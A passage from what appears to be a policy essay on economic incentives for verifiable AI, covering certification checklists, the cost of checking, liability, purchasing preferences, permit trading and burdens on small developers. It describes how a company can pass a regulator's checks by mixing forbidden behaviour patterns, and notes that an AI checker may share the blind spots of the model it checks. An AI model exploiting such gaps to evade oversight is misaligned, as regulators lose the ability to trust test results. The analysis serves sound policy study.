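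Checklists often have this problem, because a system breaks the rule if it fails any single item. Arbel's certificate covers four separate properties, so it could be vulnerable. Singh and colleagues suggest two solutions. The regulator can forbid every mixture of forbidden patterns, which drives out some honest companies, or it can replace the checklist with a weighted average. In the example, A, B and the mixture all average 80 per cent, so they would all pass or all fail. If they passed, the regulator would have admitted a model that gets a third of its Spanish answers wrong.

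In another simulation, a company mixed three forbidden patterns in equal parts. It received a profitable licence when the regulator compared the results with each pattern separately, but not when the regulator tested against all possible mixtures. This assumes that companies know how their own systems behave and respond rationally to expected earnings. A company that wrongly believed its system complied might still pay the fee and enter.

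Verifiable architectures have no automatic advantage under the theorem, because an opaque model that behaves well can also comply. Singh and colleagues treat rules about a model's internals as unenforceable because the regulator cannot observe them. A verifiable architecture could let an inspector see that a system chooses between two models by coin toss, and reject it without rejecting the honest model. A government that wants to enforce a checklist therefore has a practical reason to ask for more than test results.

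### If checking becomes scarce

Verifiable systems might also become more valuable without any policy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI is making work cheap to do, while people still need time to check it. Checking then limits how much useful work the economy can get from AI, and profits move to whoever can supply reliable data, trustworthy records and insurance against bad results. The paper points out that AI first became popular for things people could check within seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code.

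The supply of people who can check may also shrink. Experts usually learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it early in their careers, and AI is taking over that simpler work. Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

The cost of checking can matter much more than a tax credit. Suppose that checking one attempt at the $100 task takes $25 of an expert's time with the opaque model but only $5 with the verifiable one:

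| | Opaque model | Verifiable model |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of completed work | $85 | $65 |
| Cost of the attempt | $10 | $10 |
| Cost of checking | $25 | $5 |
| Buyer's gain | $50 | $50 |

Cheaper checking closes the whole 20-point gap. Arbel's credit, worth $1 here, would now be enough to tip the choice.

But the buyer can also skip the check. Suppose each unnoticed failure does $300 of harm, of which the buyer bears $20 and other people bear the rest. If the buyer uses the opaque model without checking, on average it gains $72 and other people suffer $42 of harm. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to make this choice, because they keep the gains from unchecked work while others bear much of the risk. When checking is scarce, buyers may therefore check less instead of demanding more systems that are easy to check.

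If the law made the buyer pay for all $300, skipping the check would leave it only $30, so it would check. In this example, liability gives the buyer a reason to check, and the verifiable model can then compete by making the check cheaper. Catalini and colleagues recommend stronger liability for this reason, and want governments to treat verification tools as public goods. Liability would be much less effective for harms large enough to bankrupt the firm, because it could not pay for them in full.

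Catalini and colleagues assume that human time limits checking, which is too pessimistic for software that AI can prove correct. They rightly warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, but a proof checker does not rely on a second model's opinion. Where people can state precisely what to prove, scarce human attention is likely to raise the value of gatekeepers more than that of readable models.

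### The cases compared

The table lists the main cases roughly from the weakest reward to the strongest. For the first case, which predates modern AI, the fifth column concerns unverified software.

| Case | Reward | What somebody verifies | Who judges | Can an opaque model qualify? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, class A1 | Preference in government purchasing | The design of a security core | A centre within the National Security Agency | Only outside the core | Four evaluations completed by 1998 |
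| Preference for interpretable AI | Preference in government purchasing | How interpretable the model is | The agency that buys it | Depends on a ranking nobody has written | Proposal |
| Arbel's usage credit | About 10 per cent of the price | Four properties, including interpretability | Certifiers | Probably, under early criteria | Proposal |
| Ball's certificate | Protection from claims over misuse | The developer's conduct | Licensed private bodies | Yes | California adopted voluntary audits without the protection |
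| Aguirre's safe harbour | Return to fault-based liability | Limits on the system, or a guarantee | An agency or accredited auditor | Yes | Proposal |
| US credit law | Permission to use the model for refusals | The reasons given to applicants | The lender, under federal supervision | Yes, if the lender can extract accurate reasons | In force for about 50 years |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Permission to sell | Documents, logs and an interpretable output | The seller | Yes | Law passed, with a delay proposed in 2025 |
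| Safeguarded AI | Permission to deploy, as first planned | Actions that pass through a gatekeeper | A proof checker | Yes, behind the gatekeeper | Programme changed direction before a full demonstration |
| Aguirre's adjustable treaty limit | Permission to train a larger model | A safety guarantee | An international agency | Possibly, behind a proven gatekeeper | No treaty |

If an opaque model can qualify for a reward, raising the reward may only pay its developer more. The Orange Book reserved its top class for verified designs, but the reward was too small to cover the cost of verification. The strongest rewards would cover much higher costs, but no government has yet offered one for a proof or for readable internals.

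*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that a certificate has little effect unless it counts in purchasing rules, insurance prices and regulators' decisions, because many buyers choose by price, convenience, speed or brand. A purchasing agency has an advantage over a tax authority because it knows roughly what its own tasks are worth, so it could set the bonus for a verifiable bid according to *v* instead of *c*.

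### Moving abroad

Buyers can escape an exclusion rule by moving the work to a country that allows opaque models. Suppose the move costs $50 million, paid once. A company with a million tasks a year would save $20 million a year and recover the cost in two and a half years. A company with 10,000 tasks would save only $200,000 a year and would stay. The largest buyers would therefore tend to leave first, and smaller ones would be left with the weaker product.

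A rule is harder to avoid if it depends on where the customer is rather than where the model runs. An American lender has to explain why it refused a loan, even if its supplier runs the model abroad. Such a rule works less well for internal work such as software development, because a foreign branch can use an opaque model and send home only the finished code.

A government could also favour verifiable systems by adapting emissions trading. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) notes that emissions-trading schemes in the EU, China, South Korea and California give companies free permits to pollute, partly so that they do not move to places with weaker rules. Companies can sell the permits they do not need. The paper proposes a similar scheme to make AI use less computing. To favour verifiable systems, a government could instead give each company free permits for a certain amount of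 work on opaque models, reduce the number every year and let companies trade them.

If permits to use opaque models could be traded, a company that would lose $2 per task by switching to a verifiable model could switch and sell its permits to one that would lose $20. The government could estimate from the permit price roughly what the performance gap costs buyers, which no benchmark measures directly. But opaque models would stay in use wherever their advantage was greatest, and those may be the tasks where a government most wants a verifiable system. It could withhold permits for the most dangerous uses, though companies would then request waivers.

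### Small developers

A fixed cost of verification is hardest on small developers. If certification costs $5 million a year, a developer with $1 billion in sales spends 0.5 per cent of its revenue on it, while one with $10 million spends half. Even if buyers passed on the entire 10 per cent credit through higher prices, the smaller developer would receive only $1 million a year, so it would not apply for certification.

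Entry fees cause a similar problem. One version of Singh and colleagues' scheme works only if a licence's maximum payoff is at least about 2.7 times the fee. In a small market, a fee high enough to deter bad systems might also keep out good ones. Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit that developers would get back with interest if their models caused no safety problems for a set period. This would reward good results without requiring anyone to read the model, but a start-up would have to find the money first.

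Small developers already struggle to afford computing. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that answering OpenAI's 2.5 billion daily queries would take at least 120,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of $3.6 billion. An exclusion rule could make the cost of computing less of an obstacle by keeping large developers' expensive opaque models out of the market. A company as small as Guide Labs might then win customers before the frontier developers offered verifiable systems of their own.

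A start-up with a single product would still have to get through certification, and it could run out of money if the wait were as long as it was for Orange Book evaluations. A government that wanted small developers to apply would need to pay for the evaluation and commit to a deadline for the result.
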